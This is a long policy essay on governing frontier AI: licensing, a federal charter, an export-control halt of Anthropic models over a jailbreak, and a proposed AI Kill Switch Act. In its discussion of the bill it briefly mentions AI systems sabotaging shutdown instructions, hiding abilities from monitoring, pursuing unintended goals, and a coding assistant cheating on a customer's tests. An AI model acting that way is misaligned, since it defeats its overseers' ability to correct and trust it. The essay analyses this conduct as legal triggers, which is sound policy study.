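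Representative Gabe Evans introduced the Open-Source AI Leadership Act on 27 August 2026 to increase demand for American open models, and a House subcommittee approved it five days later. According to his office's summary, *Rep. Gabe Evans' Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026), the bill would have the Commerce Department identify and address barriers to using these models. The department would also assess the risks of models from foreign adversaries and publish comparisons of their cost, abilities and use with those of American open models. The summary does not mention any duty to publish weights.

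Those comparisons could still help with the trade, since whoever sets the delay needs to know how far apart the models are. But the bill will lapse in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects them to press for frontier safety rules but considers the outcome uncertain under divided government.

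### Models that never pass

A developer could claim the safe harbour and then publish nothing because its models kept failing the evaluation. This is a realistic worry because OpenAI already rates its leading models High or Critical in cybersecurity, and waiting does not make a model less capable. Interconnects, a newsletter that favours open models, raised the concern that the government would ban or indefinitely delay any open model meaningfully stronger than GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8.

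Under this trade, a company that earns its money from closed access might prefer its open version to fail the safety evaluation, because it could then keep both the legal protection and the exclusive product. Evaluators usually worry about the opposite, that a company will exaggerate a model's safety in order to sell it. To remove the incentive to fail, the safe harbour could end after a missed release, or the developer could owe a safer substitute. *Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025) suggests one kind of substitute, a model limited to a small fraction of the frontier model's size and released after a set lag. A model that small would pass the evaluation more easily but would be less likely to compete with the best Chinese models.

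Old models that pass a safety test can still do harm. A test run when a model first appeared may be out of date by the time of its open release, so the evaluator would need to repeat it, including on altered versions, and check whether defenders have used the delay. If they haven't, the model would be due for release despite evidence for waiting, and the agreement would only postpone that conflict unless it named someone to decide.

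### From cooperation to cartel

Companies that agree on safety standards can also use them against competitors. AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel* points out that a developer that helps set a threshold has some influence over when or whether a rival's model reaches the market. The large companies also have financial ties. Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI, and Amazon has a stake in Anthropic.

Limiting the safe harbour to technical information about attacks, theft and distillation would reduce this danger. Companies would still have to make their own decisions about prices, products and the pace of research. That would rule out the joint slowdown Amodei wants, unless the government approved it separately.

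The release schedule creates its own cartel risk. If the developers set it together, they would be agreeing on when to supply open models and how good those models should be. They could all choose versions too weak to threaten their paid services and use the requirement to protect their intellectual property as an excuse. Someone outside the industry would therefore have to set the dates and a minimum level of ability. If a government agency did this and could withdraw antitrust protection from developers that failed to comply, its approval would start to resemble a licence.

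## Licensing a small number of frontier developers

Under a full licensing system, a company would need the state's permission to build or release the most capable models, and the state could revoke it. If only a few companies qualify, the result is a licensed oligopoly.

The argument for licensing a few developers as a middle path is that several rivals are safer than one monopoly, and a regulator can still watch a handful of companies closely. Customers can change supplier, employees can leave for a competitor, and inspectors can compare one company's safeguards with another's. These advantages depend on the companies remaining rivals and on newcomers having a real chance of joining or replacing them.

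### The proposals of 2023

Sam Altman suggested such a system to a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023. He recommended a new agency that would license AI projects above a certain capability level and revoke the licence of any developer that broke its safety standards. Startups and open-source projects working at a smaller scale would be exempt. When a senator raised the industry's concentration, Altman replied that having few developers at the frontier made them easier to watch, though he wanted enough of them to give consumers a choice.

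Four months later the subcommittee's leaders, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, published a framework for a law. An independent body would license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models (the framework's example was GPT-4) and of models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To keep a licence, a developer would have to manage risks, test models before deployment and report harmful incidents. GPT-4 soon became a dated example, because within a year Meta had published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, which was roughly as capable.

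Congress enacted neither proposal, and Altman became less enthusiastic about licensing. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for American leadership in AI. Supporting licensing is compatible in principle with opposing such a requirement, since an agency can license a company without approving each of its models. But a licence that never lets the agency stop a dangerous model would give supporters of centralization little of what they want.

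By late 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence and a suspension of advanced development until the department had set safety requirements, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. His bill would also permanently ban superintelligence. Senator Maria Cantwell had proposed a milder framework. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reports that developers would have to pass independent audits against federal standards before releasing the most dangerous models, but does not mention a licence.

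### Jayapal's National AI Charter

Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Seattle, tried hardest to address both fears in a single licence. On 1 October 2026 she published a framework under which every AI company would need a federal charter to do business in the United States. Her office's *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (2026) describes it as a combination of the national bank charter with the testing required for nuclear materials and dangerous weapons. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), which gives most of the details below, reports that it was still only a framework at the end of November. Some other press reports called it a bill.

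A company worth less than $1 billion would apply to a new National AI Charter Authority, funded by charter fees and advised by a bipartisan council of state attorneys general. A company worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress. The threshold therefore only determines who gives permission, and no company is exempt from needing it. Because the threshold is based on a company's value, a startup could cross it by raising money from investors before it had sold anything.

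Today a federal official, the Comptroller of the Currency, charters banks under general rules, but in 1816 Congress itself chartered the Second Bank of the United States for twenty years. The bank paid Senator Daniel Webster as a lawyer, and during its fight for survival he reminded its president by letter that his retainer was overdue. Congress voted to renew the charter, but President Andrew Jackson vetoed the renewal in 1832, and the charter lapsed in 1836. Large AI companies would have a similar reason to cultivate members of Congress.

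Charters would need reapproval every ten years. National bank charters have had no expiry date since 1927, so the requirement is a real concession to people who fear permanent power. But ten years is a long time in AI. A charter granted in 2019, when OpenAI published GPT-2, would not expire until 2029.

The charter would also bar a company from owning both AI infrastructure, such as chips and data centres, and AI systems. Amazon, which runs a cloud business and develops its own models, would have to choose between the two, as would Nvidia, which makes chips and publishes open models. Chartered companies would have to stay out of search, social media and sectors such as retail, banking and pharmaceuticals. The framework also bans cross-ownership, shared directors and exclusive bundling deals, which would presumably end Microsoft's stake in OpenAI and Amazon's in Anthropic.

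Each company's board would include a technical safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate. An independent chief safety officer would report to the board, and executives would certify safety and compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury. The three directors might be outvoted, depending on the size of the board, but they could learn of problems that a regulator would otherwise discover only from press reports. The certificates are less useful against loss of control, because an executive can honestly certify safety and compliance while the company's agents are doing something nobody has noticed, as the European Commission found with OpenAI and Anthropic.

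Before releasing a high-risk system, a developer would have to demonstrate its safety in an isolated government facility and get federal approval. Officials and certified nonprofits could keep testing it after release. A company that broke the rules badly enough could lose its charter. Common Dreams' *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter* calls this "essentially" a corporate death penalty.

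### What the charter leaves undefined

The framework does not define "AI company". The term might cover only model developers, or it might also include a hospital that adapts an open model for its own use or a website that hosts models made by others. Broadband Breakfast adds that it is unclear how the separation rules would apply to particular corporate structures.

The standard for approval is also uncertain. In The Capitol Forum's *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (2026), Jayapal writes that the charter would ban models with catastrophic risks, including any scenario in which AI could escape human control, help build weapons of mass destruction "or facilitate crime". No general-purpose model could meet this standard if it were taken literally, because a model that can write letters can also write fraudulent ones. The authority would have to decide how much help with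 crime is too much, and that decision would affect approvals more than anything in the framework.

Open weights pose another problem because companies would have to maintain an emergency shutdown that federal inspectors could trigger. If this duty covers every downloaded copy, chartered companies could never publish weights, and the charter would centralize the technology far more than Jayapal's speeches against monopoly suggest. If it covers only systems the company runs itself, companies could still publish weights, but the shutdown would not work on downloaded copies.

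Foreign developers could also avoid the charter by publishing weights without doing business in the United States. Congress could forbid American companies to host or use such models, but that would bring back the ban on Chinese open models that the startups opposed in July.

The charter is unlikely to become law soon in any case. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and more than half of voters in one exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. But President Trump opposes new restrictions on the industry, and overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and up to 290 in the House.

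### Howard's case against licences

Howard's 2023 objection to licences applies almost unchanged to the charter. Under a licence, a newcomer must ask permission before developing a model as good as the best existing one, so the burden falls on the companies that might unseat the leaders. The leaders have a head start because they have full access to their own models. They also collect data from their users, and Google designs its own chips and runs its own data centres.

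He also expects the regulator to be weak against the companies it licenses. The companies know far more about their models than officials do, so the regulator would depend on them for information. Ambitious people would seek jobs at the companies or at the government departments that grant licences. Economists call the result regulatory capture, where an agency comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control.

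Licensing would also be difficult to enforce. Howard argues that volunteers could pool their gaming computers over the internet to train a model, so the state would eventually have to watch everyone's machines. This argument is more convincing for older levels of capability, which become cheaper to match every year, than for the most capable models. Home computers exchange data much more slowly than chips in the same building, and nobody has yet trained a leading model this way.

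An oligopoly has already formed without licences. In June 2026, members of Congress published a draft bill that would regulate developers with a frontier model and at least $500 million in annual revenue. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI as companies the bill would cover. High costs have kept the group small so far, and licensing risks keeping newcomers out even after costs fall.

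### What bank charters suggest about entry

Jayapal's model is the bank charter, so banking offers a test of Howard's claim. American banks needed charters long before the 2008 financial crisis, and new ones kept opening. Robert Adams and Jacob Gramlich, economists at the Federal Reserve, counted more than 2,000 new banks between 1990 and 2008, or over 100 a year. From 2009 to 2013 there were seven. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond found no similar collapse in the previous fifty years.

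Many bankers blamed the rules that followed the crisis. In 2009, for example, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation extended its special supervision of new banks from three years to seven. But interest rates had also fallen close to zero. A bank earns much of its income from the difference between what it charges borrowers and what it pays depositors, and very low rates narrow that difference.

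To separate the two causes, Adams and Gramlich used data from 1976 to 2013 to estimate how economic conditions affect the decision to open a bank. They concluded that at least 75% of the decline would have happened without any change in regulation. If about 100 fewer banks opened each year, the new rules accounted for at most 25 of that drop.

Later events make the economic explanation look less complete. If low rates had been the main obstacle, new banks should have returned in large numbers when rates rose above 5% in 2023, but by the end of 2024 far fewer than 100 were opening each year. Other conditions had also changed, including competition from financial technology companies, so this doesn't prove that regulation was the main cause, but it suggests that the 75% estimate should not be too reassuring.

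Regulators also had a reason to be strict. According to a 2016 study by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, 12.8% of the banks founded between 2000 and 2008 later failed, compared with 4.9% of small established banks. The centralizing camp could fairly reply to Howard that a licence rightly keeps out some newcomers.

Many new banks opened in the years before 2008 despite needing a charter, but strict charter terms can reduce entry. Wrongly rejecting an applicant would matter more in AI. Banking could lose 25 entrants a year and still have thousands of banks, but if only one serious newcomer reaches the AI frontier every few years, rejecting it would close the market to new companies. American banks can also choose between a federal and a state charter, so one hostile regulator cannot shut out an applicant. Jayapal's framework would let states add stricter rules of their own, which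 would give an AI company more regulators to satisfy but no second place to apply for a license.

### Exemptions, separation and expiry

The usual reply to Howard is to exempt small developers. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026 with a Republican and a Democratic sponsor, covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). At the prices used earlier for the European threshold, a training run that large would cost about $112 million in rented chips, so almost every university and startup would be exempt.

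An exemption like this protects small companies, but it ends when one of them becomes a serious competitor, which is the moment that worries Howard. By then the company can probably afford the paperwork, but it cannot control whether the authority grants it a license. Clear published criteria, a deadline for decisions and a right of appeal would therefore help a newcomer more than a higher threshold.

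Separating cloud businesses from model development addresses a different advantage of the leading companies. A cloud company that also develops models can give itself the best chips first or charge its competitors more. If it had no models of its own, it would have less reason to do either, and a newcomer could rent computing power on fairer terms. Jayapal expects alternative models to emerge once the large technology companies no longer dominate. Separation has a drawback for the centralizing camp, because a developer that rents all its computers has to trust another company with the security of its weights.

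A charter that lapses unless Congress renews it may offer a way to take power back, but renewal could become automatic if hospitals, banks and the army come to depend on the company's models, because a lapse would harm them too. Expiry would be more credible if the authority had to prepare for it, for example by making sure customers could move to another supplier. A shorter term would also help, although companies that must seek approval every three years may spend more of their time on politics.

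### Equal access and Regulated Source

Lawmakers could also require licence holders to serve all customers on the same terms, as they have long required of railways and telephone companies. A developer could then not refuse to serve a startup for competing with the developer's products. This would make the licensed companies' power less damaging to everyone else. But customers would still have access only through a chat window or a paid API, and Howard's main complaint is about the gap between that access and having the full model, which the company would keep.

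A proposal called Regulated Source would narrow that gap. A publicly accountable regulator would set transparent standards of conduct, and any organization that met them could use the others' code and technical knowledge. Members would have less reason to race, since each would have to share whatever it discovered. The proposal cites the International Atomic Energy Agency as its nearest precedent. The agency inspects nuclear facilities and helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully, but it cannot make a private company hand over its designs, which Regulated Source would require.

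One objection to Regulated Source is that it centralizes AI more than closed development does. Closed developers make separate decisions, keep separate secrets and need nobody's permission to start. Under Regulated Source, one body would decide who may see the most advanced work, and an organization that lost its approval would lose access to all of that work at once. Members might also build on the same code, so one hidden flaw could affect all of them.

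The objection is strong, but it compares the proposal with closed development that is more open than usual. Outsiders now have no right to see anything that OpenAI or Anthropic keeps secret, whereas Regulated Source would give every qualified applicant a way to get access. A university might well gain if the criteria were objective and a court could enforce them, but the objection would be right if the regulator had wide discretion. Either way, supporters of centralization would have to worry about theft, because the secrets would be only as safe as they were at the least careful member. Companies would also have less reason to spend billions on a discovery that they must immediately give to their rivals.

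### The accord of September 2026

While Jayapal was preparing her framework, the White House chose an arrangement without licences. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court.

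Howard's objection to licences doesn't apply to a voluntary accord, because a newcomer can train a model without signing it or needing official permission. For the same reason, the accord gives the centralizing camp very little. A company could ignore its auditor without losing its right to operate, or avoid having an auditor by not signing.

The accord still gives its signatories a direct relationship with the president on how to supervise AI, which a newcomer lacks. If Congress later turned the accord's terms into law, the six companies would have helped write the rules and would already comply with them. Cantwell's framework seems a better compromise on this point, because it would make tests and audits compulsory without letting an agency choose who may compete.

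### Licences to publish weights

Requiring a licence to publish a model's weights may also conflict with the First Amendment of the US Constitution, which protects freedom of speech. Courts are especially suspicious of laws that make people get permission before they publish. Ben Vagle writes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Lawfare, 2026) that it is unclear whether weights are speech, but that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections either way.

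The closest precedents concern encryption software, which the US government once treated as a weapon for export purposes. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Weights fit this reasoning less well, because a training process produces them and nobody can read billions of numbers to learn what someone meant. But researchers publish weights so that others can study them, and a court might see that as part of a scientific exchange.

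For licences that restrict speech, the standard protections come from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The Supreme Court required three things:

- The censor must go to court to stop a film, and must prove that the law doesn't protect it.
- Any restraint before the court rules must be brief and last only for a fixed period.
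- The court must decide promptly.

Other cases require narrow and definite standards, so that an official cannot refuse a licence because he dislikes the applicant. Applying these rules to model weights would address much of what the decentralizing camp fears from a licensing board. The government would have to identify the danger and defend its evidence before a judge, which is close to what the startups asked for in their July 2026 letter.

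The two camps would clash over the deadline. If the film board missed its deadline, the cinema could show the film and the damage was small, but under the same rule a developer could publish weights that nobody can recall if an agency had not finished its biological tests in time. Lawmakers could instead keep the weights private until the tests were complete, but an agency could then block a release just by working slowly. Both sides might tolerate a fixed period with one extension, which only a judge could grant.

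A court might not demand all of this. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), a case about permits for park events, the Supreme Court decided that the *Freedman* procedures do not apply to permits that have nothing to do with the content of speech. A government could argue that it licenses weights because of what they can do, such as help someone make a virus, and not because of any idea they express. It would still have to set clear standards and allow applicants to go to court. The advantage of Vagle's approach is that it would put the protections in the law however the courts decide.

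### Rivals or a bloc

The argument for licensing several developers depends on them checking one another. A company has a reason to expose a careless rival if it can win that rival's customers. Developers have sometimes checked one another already: OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and Anthropic did not sign the open-weights letter that OpenAI and Google signed.

But a small, closed group also finds it easier to cooperate against outsiders. In a standard economic model, *n* identical companies can share a monopoly's profit equally, or one of them can cheat by undercutting the others. The cheat takes the whole profit once, after which competition destroys it for everyone. Let *δ* be the value of a dollar in the next period compared with a dollar today. Cooperation pays when

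*δ* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*

For an agreement among ten companies to hold, each must value next period's dollar at 90 cents or more. The minimum falls to 83 cents with six companies and 67 cents with three, so a smaller group of licence holders can sustain an agreement with less patience. The model also assumes that no newcomer can undercut them all, which a strict licence would guarantee. Real AI companies sell different products and cannot always see when a rival cheats, so cooperation would be harder than the formula suggests.

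The companies share interests in dealing with the state as well as in prices. By October 2026 AI companies were seeking an antitrust exemption broad enough to cover a joint slowdown. Anthropic drafted a bill that would let only federal judges halt a model, and only for an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, according to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*. Anthropic defends the bill as sensible policy, and strict limits on government power also suit people who fear an overbearing state, but such limits would benefit Anthropic's competitors as much as Anthropic. Licence holders seem likely to watch each other for safety failures, since one company gains from another's mistake, but to bargain together over how strictly the government may treat them.

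If every charter expired in the same year, the companies could negotiate as a bloc, and Congress could hardly refuse to renew them all. If the charters expired one per year instead, each company would have to defend its own record while its rivals stood to gain from its failure.

The number of licence holders also affects whether the government can carry out its threats. If it closed one of ten similar companies, customers could move to the other nine, but if there were only three, a large part of the economy might suddenly lose its supplier, and the two remaining companies would be more powerful than before. A regulator that foresees this will hesitate to revoke a licence, and companies that know this will take its threats less seriously.

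## Emergency powers over AI models that expire

The United States has no licensing system for AI, but in June 2026 its government forced two frontier models off the market with a single letter. An emergency power like this lets officials stop a model within hours, before anyone has agreed on a permanent regulator, which is what the centralizing camp would want in a crisis. If the power also expires on a fixed date, the decentralizing camp gets some assurance that a crisis will not end in permanent control. The US government has so far used its emergency power without a fixed expiry date.

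### The order of June 2026

On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, requiring it to obtain a licence before any foreign national could use Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5, its two most capable models. Fable, which Anthropic had released only that week, was a version of Mythos with extra safeguards (Albergotti, *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, 2026). The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

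The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. According to Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, a researcher at Amazon had found one in Fable, and Amazon's chief executive told officials about it. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, quotes David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, as saying that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic disputed how serious the jailbreak was. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it replied that it had seen only a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read a program and repair its faults. It said the jailbreak had found a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without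 one.

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a particular company needs a licence for a particular export. The Commerce Department had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for Lutnick's letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Separate regulations let the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The department had never used these grounds against all foreigners.

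Both grounds also depend on the doubtful claim that letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. When a person in Toronto sends Fable a question, the weights stay on Anthropic's servers and only the answer crosses the border. The department had concluded in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

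The department could reply that a foreign company can distil a model by training its own on the answers, so access eventually gives the technology away. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the department's own regulations weaken this reply. Showing a foreigner in the United States a program's source code counts as an export, but giving them the compiled version, which only a computer can easily read, does not. The regulations exempt the compiled version even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source from it.

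The department lifted the controls in two stages. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted a list of trusted organizations and their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's own foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. Companies defending critical infrastructure thus regained the more powerful model, while the public still had neither. On 30 June, 18 days after the first letter, the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned worldwide the next day.

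*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists three conditions Anthropic had to accept: detecting and fixing security risks, working with the government on protocols for these and future models, and reporting malicious activity. Lutnick also reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

### How little limited the order

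No legal analysis of the letter mentions an end date, so the ban would apparently have lasted until the Commerce Department lifted it. Lutnick also did not need anyone else's agreement. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications but do not have to approve is-informed letters, as S&P Global (2026) reported.

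Courts had only limited power to review the order. The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to challenge federal agencies. A challenger therefore has to argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the department lacked the authority. The department lifted the order a week later, so a judge had little time to rule and Legion had little left to gain from the suit.

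Courts can take months to rule on a government measure. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic as a supply-chain risk in February. In August Judge Rita Lin struck down that decision, finding that the government had violated the company's constitutional rights, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). A challenge to the June order that took as long would have been decided months after the order ended.

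An end date alone would not have helped Anthropic much either, because Lutnick could have sent a new letter when the first one expired. A time limit is only effective if officials are also barred from repeating an order without new evidence.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Congress began work on a more explicit power within weeks. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill was still in committee in late November and that Lieu, elected House Democratic Caucus chair on 18 November, wanted it passed before the current Congress ended in early January.

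The bill covers AI systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, roughly the price of a training run of 10²⁶ operations at the rates used earlier. The company offering the system to others must also have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Such companies would have to keep the technical ability to cut off users or shut the system down. Under the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to use it after any of these incidents:

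- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
- It hides an ability, intention or action from monitoring.
- It pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

The Secretary would act through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but would not need their consent. The company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration. The order would stay in force during that process, and the request would fail if the Secretary did not answer within five days. The company could also petition a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order, but the bill sets no deadline for the court.

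A company that defied an order would face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, and one that broke the bill's other rules up to $2 million a day. The higher penalty would be severe for the smallest company covered, which might earn $1.4 million a day from its model. But a company earning more than $7.3 billion a year from a model earns more than $20 million a day, so it might lose less by paying the penalty than by obeying the order. The government would then need a court order, which the bill allows it to seek.

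The bill sets no expiry date for the power or for any order. The Secretary must review every year which companies and systems the law covers, but would have to reconsider an order only if the company asked. The Secretary must also report each order to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline for the report, and Congress would not have to vote. Because the bill requires action to be proportionate to the incident, a company could argue that a long shutdown had become disproportionate, but it would have to go to court within 60 days of the original order.

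The triggers would also miss some important cases. The Secretary could act only after an incident, so a test that revealed a new ability to attack power grids would not be enough. Incidents during structured testing do not count, so the law might not have applied to the Hugging Face breach, which began inside one of OpenAI's evaluations. The bill would probably not have covered the June jailbreak either, because a model that helps a user who has tricked it is not obviously pursuing a goal of its own. In a similar case, the government could still use export controls, which the bill does not change. But the fourth trigger is very broad. Read literally, it would cover a programming assistant that cheated on a customer's tests to make its code look finished.

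### Anthropic's alternative

Anthropic proposed a different arrangement in the framework it published the same month as the order. An agency could pursue fines, block further releases or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use, but only for specific violations. These include a missing risk report, an evaluator given too little time or access, and a finding by the developer or its evaluator that the model poses a significant catastrophic risk.

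Anthropic offers lawmakers a choice of safeguards against abuse of this authority. One is to make the agency sue for any remedy. If a catastrophe were imminent, the agency might impose a provisional measure first, but the measure would be reversed after a set period unless a court upheld it. Under this safeguard, each order has an expiry date, but the power to issue orders is permanent. Anthropic does not suggest how long the period should be. If it is too short, independent experts may not have time to reproduce the danger, but if it is too long, a harmless model may lose its customers before a judge sees the evidence.

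Anthropic's later draft bill, mentioned in the section on licensing, would require a court order to halt a model. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington for the order, and no other federal agency could suspend a model. Unlike the Kill Switch Act, the bill would therefore close off other routes to a shutdown. Outside evaluators would have 72 hours to tell the department about an imminent danger.

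| | June 2026 order | AI Kill Switch Act | Provisional measure in Anthropic's framework | Anthropic's draft bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Risk of use by foreign military intelligence | An incident that has already occurred | Imminent catastrophic risk | Near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Who can halt the model | Commerce Department | Secretary of Homeland Security | An agency at first, then a court | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
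| If nobody takes a further step | The model stays off | The model stays off | The model comes back after a set period | The model never goes off |

The bottom row matters most to the two camps, because officials are busy and courts are slow. Delay keeps a model off under the Kill Switch Act but running under Anthropic's draft. The latter suits Anthropic as a seller of models, but could be disastrous if a model really were helping someone spread a virus. The provisional measure splits the harm from delay between the two camps, since the model is off at first and comes back later.

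### How a sunset clause works

A sunset clause ends a power on a set date unless someone renews it, so the power's supporters must assemble the votes to keep it, instead of its opponents having to assemble the votes to repeal it. To repeal a permanent power against the president's wishes, Congress must override a veto, which takes two-thirds of each chamber. If the power is due to expire, 218 representatives can end it by voting against renewal. In the Senate, 41 members can usually do so, because closing debate takes 60 votes.

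Much then depends on who must renew and what happens to measures already in force. Three American laws have handled these choices differently.

Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, which requires only notifying Congress and publishing a notice in the Federal Register. President Carter declared an emergency over Iran in November 1979, and it was still in force 45 years later. By the mid-2020s, more than 40 emergencies were in force. The act originally let Congress end an emergency by a majority vote in each chamber, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that such votes need the president's signature. When Congress voted twice in 2019 to end the emergency President Trump had declared to build a border wall, he vetoed both resolutions. The House voted 248 to 181 to override the first veto, well short of the required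 two-thirds. Congress did end the Covid-19 emergency in 2023, with President Biden's signature, about a month before he planned to end it himself.

Sixteen of the surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 were to expire at the end of 2005 unless Congress renewed them. After two short extensions, Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006 and kept expiry dates on the other two. One of those two, Section 215, was used by the National Security Agency to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. After Edward Snowden revealed the programme in 2013, the approaching deadline gave its critics leverage. The remaining temporary powers lapsed for a day in 2015 before Congress restored them and banned the bulk collection. They lapsed again in March 2020, and Congress did not restore them.

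Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each person. Congress created it in 2008 and renewed it for several years at a time in 2012, 2018 and 2024. When it was about to expire in April 2026, the House rejected both a five-year and an 18-month renewal and approved an extension of only a few days, as Kim reported in *House approves short-term extension of key surveillance law* (2026). At the end of the month, the House voted 261 to 111 to extend it for another 45 days, according to KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026).

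President Trump then named Bill Pulte, a housing official known for attacking the president's opponents, as acting Director of National Intelligence. Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026) explains that Democrats who supported the surveillance refused to renew it while Pulte was the choice for the job. On 11 June the House rejected a three-week extension by 218 votes to 198. Townhall's *Foreign Surveillance Vote Fails in House Despite Trump's Push for Extension* (2026) notes that the measure needed two-thirds under the fast-track procedure but did not win even a simple majority. Section 702 expired the following night, a few hours after Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic.

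The surveillance itself continued. A transition clause keeps existing authorizations in force until they run out, and the intelligence court had reportedly granted a one-year authorization in March. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that agencies could continue for up to a year from the date of that order. Lawmakers who write a sunset clause for AI would also have to decide whether orders issued under a power should outlast it. The expiry date gives a developer little relief if a halt on its model stays in force, but if the halt ends with the power, a dangerous model can come back into use overnight because of a political quarrel.

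A sunset seems to do little when the executive renews its own power. When Congress has to renew the power, the deadline can force real concessions, as it did in 2015, but many powers still become permanent. Before the 2026 lapse, members of Congress voted partly on whether they trusted the person who would hold the power, and whether foreign spies and terrorists had become less dangerous mattered little. The decentralizing camp would call trust in the officeholder a good reason for a vote, and the centralizing camp would call it an alarming one.

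### Ackerman's rising supermajorities

In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), the Yale constitutional lawyer Bruce Ackerman proposed a way to stop renewal from becoming routine. He was writing about detention and other powers that governments take after a terrorist attack. Under his proposal, the president could act alone for only a week or two. A simple majority in Congress could then extend the emergency for about two months. The next two-month extension would need 60%, the one after that 70%, and all later ones 80%. He took the idea partly from South Africa, whose constitution requires a majority to extend a state of emergency the first time and 60% after that.

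Ackerman reasoned that a frightened majority might agree to almost anything, but that 80% of a legislature will keep agreeing only if the danger is obvious to nearly everyone. He also wanted the opposition to control the committees that oversee the emergency, so that legislators would know what the government was doing before they voted. Under his proposal, the state would compensate innocent people it had detained. For AI, the state might compensate a developer whose halted model turned out to be harmless, which would give officials a financial reason not to halt models carelessly.

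Suppose the government halts a company's newest closed model on 1 March 2027, after a test shows the model can break into well-defended power grids. If every member votes, Ackerman's schedule works as follows.

| Period of the halt | Share needed | House votes | Senate votes | Representatives who could end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 March | None | None | None | None |
| 8 March to 8 May | Majority | 218 | 51 | 218 |
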